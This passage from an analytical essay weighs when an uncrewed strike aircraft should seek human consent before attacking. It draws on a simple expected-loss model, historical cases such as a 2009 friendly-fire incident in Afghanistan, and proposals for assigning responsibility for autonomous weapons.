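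The survival argument is weaker for uncrewed aircraft than for crewed ones. After Iran shot down an American F-15E on 2 April 2026, the United States used 155 aircraft to rescue its crew of two, according to CSIS. An uncrewed aircraft has no crew to rescue. Kendall (2026), in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, thinks commanders may generally sacrifice uncrewed systems for a tactical advantage if the cost isn't prohibitive. Kendall presents this as an attraction of autonomy, but it also supports asking for consent. A commander willing to sacrifice an aircraft to draw enemy fire has little reason to object to risking it to make the request.

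However, a stealthy, long-range aircraft is unlikely to be cheap. An air force might have only a few, and losing one could also mean giving up the next ten targets. L would then be much higher than the price of the aircraft.

Any delay can let a fleeting target escape. In October 2001 an armed American Predator drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Mohammed Omar, who escaped. The Independent, citing a New Yorker report, said that bureaucracy in the chain of command had lost the Americans the chance to kill him. *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike*, published in The Atlantic in 2015, instead attributes his escape to a botched missile attack by the CIA and describes a dispute with the Air Force over who controlled the drone. The case is therefore weak evidence that asking for consent loses targets, but better evidence that commanders should settle before takeoff who can give consent.

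Some fleeting targets may need less checking. Brennan Deveraux of the US Army War College considers attacks on air defences the most straightforward case for letting machines hunt by themselves. Air-defence radars have distinctive signals, and finding them can take a long search deep in enemy territory (Deveraux 2026, *A Human-Centric Framework*). According to War on the Rocks, it is also easier to imagine proving that software can accurately target ships and planes than that it can target individual people.

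These targets have a low e in the cost test. But a radar gives off its distinctive signal only while it is switched on, and the signal doesn't show who is standing beside it. Experience with older autonomous systems may not settle the matter either. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes the most urgent issue as the spread of modern AI into a wider range of operations than those earlier, more limited systems covered.

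### A mistaken approval with good communications

Consent can fail even when every message gets through. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan. The platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight and had taken casualties. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire.

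They fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one with a gunshot and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls having "still got it wrong" despite persistent air support, working radios and elite soldiers.

All the reports agreed, which probably made the mistake harder to catch. According to Ramos, the intercepts showed that enemy fighters were near, and the snipers and gunners saw people moving. If nobody had separately established who those people were, the agreement between the reports didn't show that they were the enemy fighters. The operator of a silent aircraft could make the same mistake if a satellite, a radar and a camera all detect a vehicle in the field but none of them shows whose it is.

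Kendall and others who favour delegation could cite this case in support. Ramos concedes that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat. Ramos writes, "AI computes; it does not judge." A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers try to infer intent from behaviour and context, whereas software compares the picture with patterns it has learned. Ramos doubts that more data or computing power will remove this difference.

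The 2009 case supports using software to help test the evidence before someone approves an attack. It doesn't prove that a person will judge better, since a person made the mistake. The limits Ramos describes also may not be permanent. AI has improved quickly at tasks that people once thought needed human judgement, so a commander should rely more on tests with realistic scenes than on general beliefs about what computers can do.

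Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in places with little clutter, such as high altitude or the open ocean. A silent aircraft may fly at high altitude, but its target is on the ground. A launcher alone in a desert is closer to the conditions Ramos describes than one parked in a village.

Ramos's argument is also difficult to apply here because Ramos was on the mountain and had followed the fight for 20 hours, while the aircraft's operator may have only a picture and 20 seconds. An operator with so little context can add less to the software's answer. If commanders want human judgement near the target, they should choose someone who has followed the mission and knows where friendly forces are, even if the aircraft can send only one short message.

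### Responsibility and restraint

Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision had been Ramos's own and took responsibility for it. Consent lets an investigator identify who approved the strike and ask what that person knew.

An operator's approval may mean very little, though. Carey argues that an operator who approves a machine's targets within seconds is often just "laundering the machine's judgment". Carey would hold commanders responsible for choices they can make slowly, such as how to classify an area, so that investigators can check who drew each boundary and whether it was right at the time.

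Deveraux also places responsibility earlier in the process, arguing that people are always in control because they design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. Under this proposal, a trained and certified staff that planned a lawful attack would have exercised enough judgement to launch an autonomous weapon. Units would have to report and investigate mistakes, and the Pentagon might keep a database of them, as it does for aviation accidents.

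Kendall would hold designers, testers, buyers, commanders and political leaders to a legal duty to ensure the weapon follows the law of war, with strict liability in some cases. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly argues that any gap in accountability results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions and is not an inevitable result of AI.

These proposals show that responsibility doesn't always need a last-minute request, but they work best when the scene is one the planners expected. If a bus has parked beside the launcher, the planners may have approved the aircraft, the area and the type of target without anyone deciding to attack next to a bus. Investigators could still blame the commander for trusting the software in that area, but outsiders could find this hard to judge. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) asks how a constitutional government can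 control opaque algorithms in a military that works largely in secret. Few people outside the armed forces could check whether the estimate of e was honest.

Armed forces have sometimes held back from autonomous attack even when the technology seemed ready. In the 1990s the US Air Force developed the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small powered weapon designed to search a wide area and attack mobile targets by itself. It tested well, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Deveraux cites former deputy defense secretary Robert Work, who said leaders feared it would hit the wrong things, especially as the search area grew or the mission lasted longer. Tan notes that Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out an entire attack alone, but the operator still makes the final decision.

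Major General Scott Jobe gave a similar assurance about the Air Force's planned drones in 2022: "I'm not going to have this robot go out and just start shooting things." The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say* reports that, in the same discussion, Jobe welcomed the new ways of managing risk that such aircraft offered. The Pentagon also faces pressure to delegate more. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee that stressed ultimate human responsibility in June 2026 also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

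Requests also limit how many attacks a force can carry out, because each request needs a person's attention. The cost test does not account for this limit. Suppose better software cuts the chance of a wrong strike from 5% to 2.5%, and commanders who no longer need to ask order three times as many strikes. For every 100 strikes they would have ordered before, they now order 300, and the number of wrong strikes rises from 5 to 7.5 on average.

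Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, expects well-designed weapons with suitable controls to improve the ethical use of force. Such weapons could do so in each strike without doing so across a whole war. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, would ask whether current choices are likely to lead to a more violent future, instead of what it takes to make weapons comply with the law.

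### Can a wrongful strike have a price?

Some critics would reject any test that weighs consent against the risk of asking for it. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz argue that there are limits to how systematic violence may become, and point to its role in colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide. In the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, the ethicist Charles Camosy quotes the UN Secretary-General's statement that some decisions "must remain forever human", and denies that an action is permissible just because it can achieve a legitimate military goal.

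The objection is right that the test can help only in choosing among options that are already permitted. A high L doesn't remove the duty to verify a target or the duty to cancel an unlawful attack. If the evidence is too weak for a lawful strike, no risk to the aircraft can justify firing without asking.

A commander who rules out firing without consent must still choose between asking and leaving. On the base values, leaving has an expected loss of 9.5, because the aircraft gives up a strike that is 95% likely to be proper, while asking has an expected loss of 3.55. Asking remains better until q passes about 17%, three times the limit in the original test. So a commander who takes the duty to ask seriously should accept more danger to the aircraft, but should still call off the attack at some point.

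A policy of leaving whenever there is doubt also puts civilians at risk, because a missed launcher may fire on a city. Commanders weigh the two dangers when they choose a policy, even if they don't say how, but nobody can check their reasoning unless they state it.

The answer depends heavily on those weights. With the other inputs at their base values, asking is better than firing without consent only if a wrongful strike is at least about 5.5 times as bad as a missed one. The attackers set that ratio, but civilians near the target suffer most of the harm if it is too low. That is a good reason for people outside the unit to set it before the mission, and for investigators to compare the estimates with what the strikes hit.
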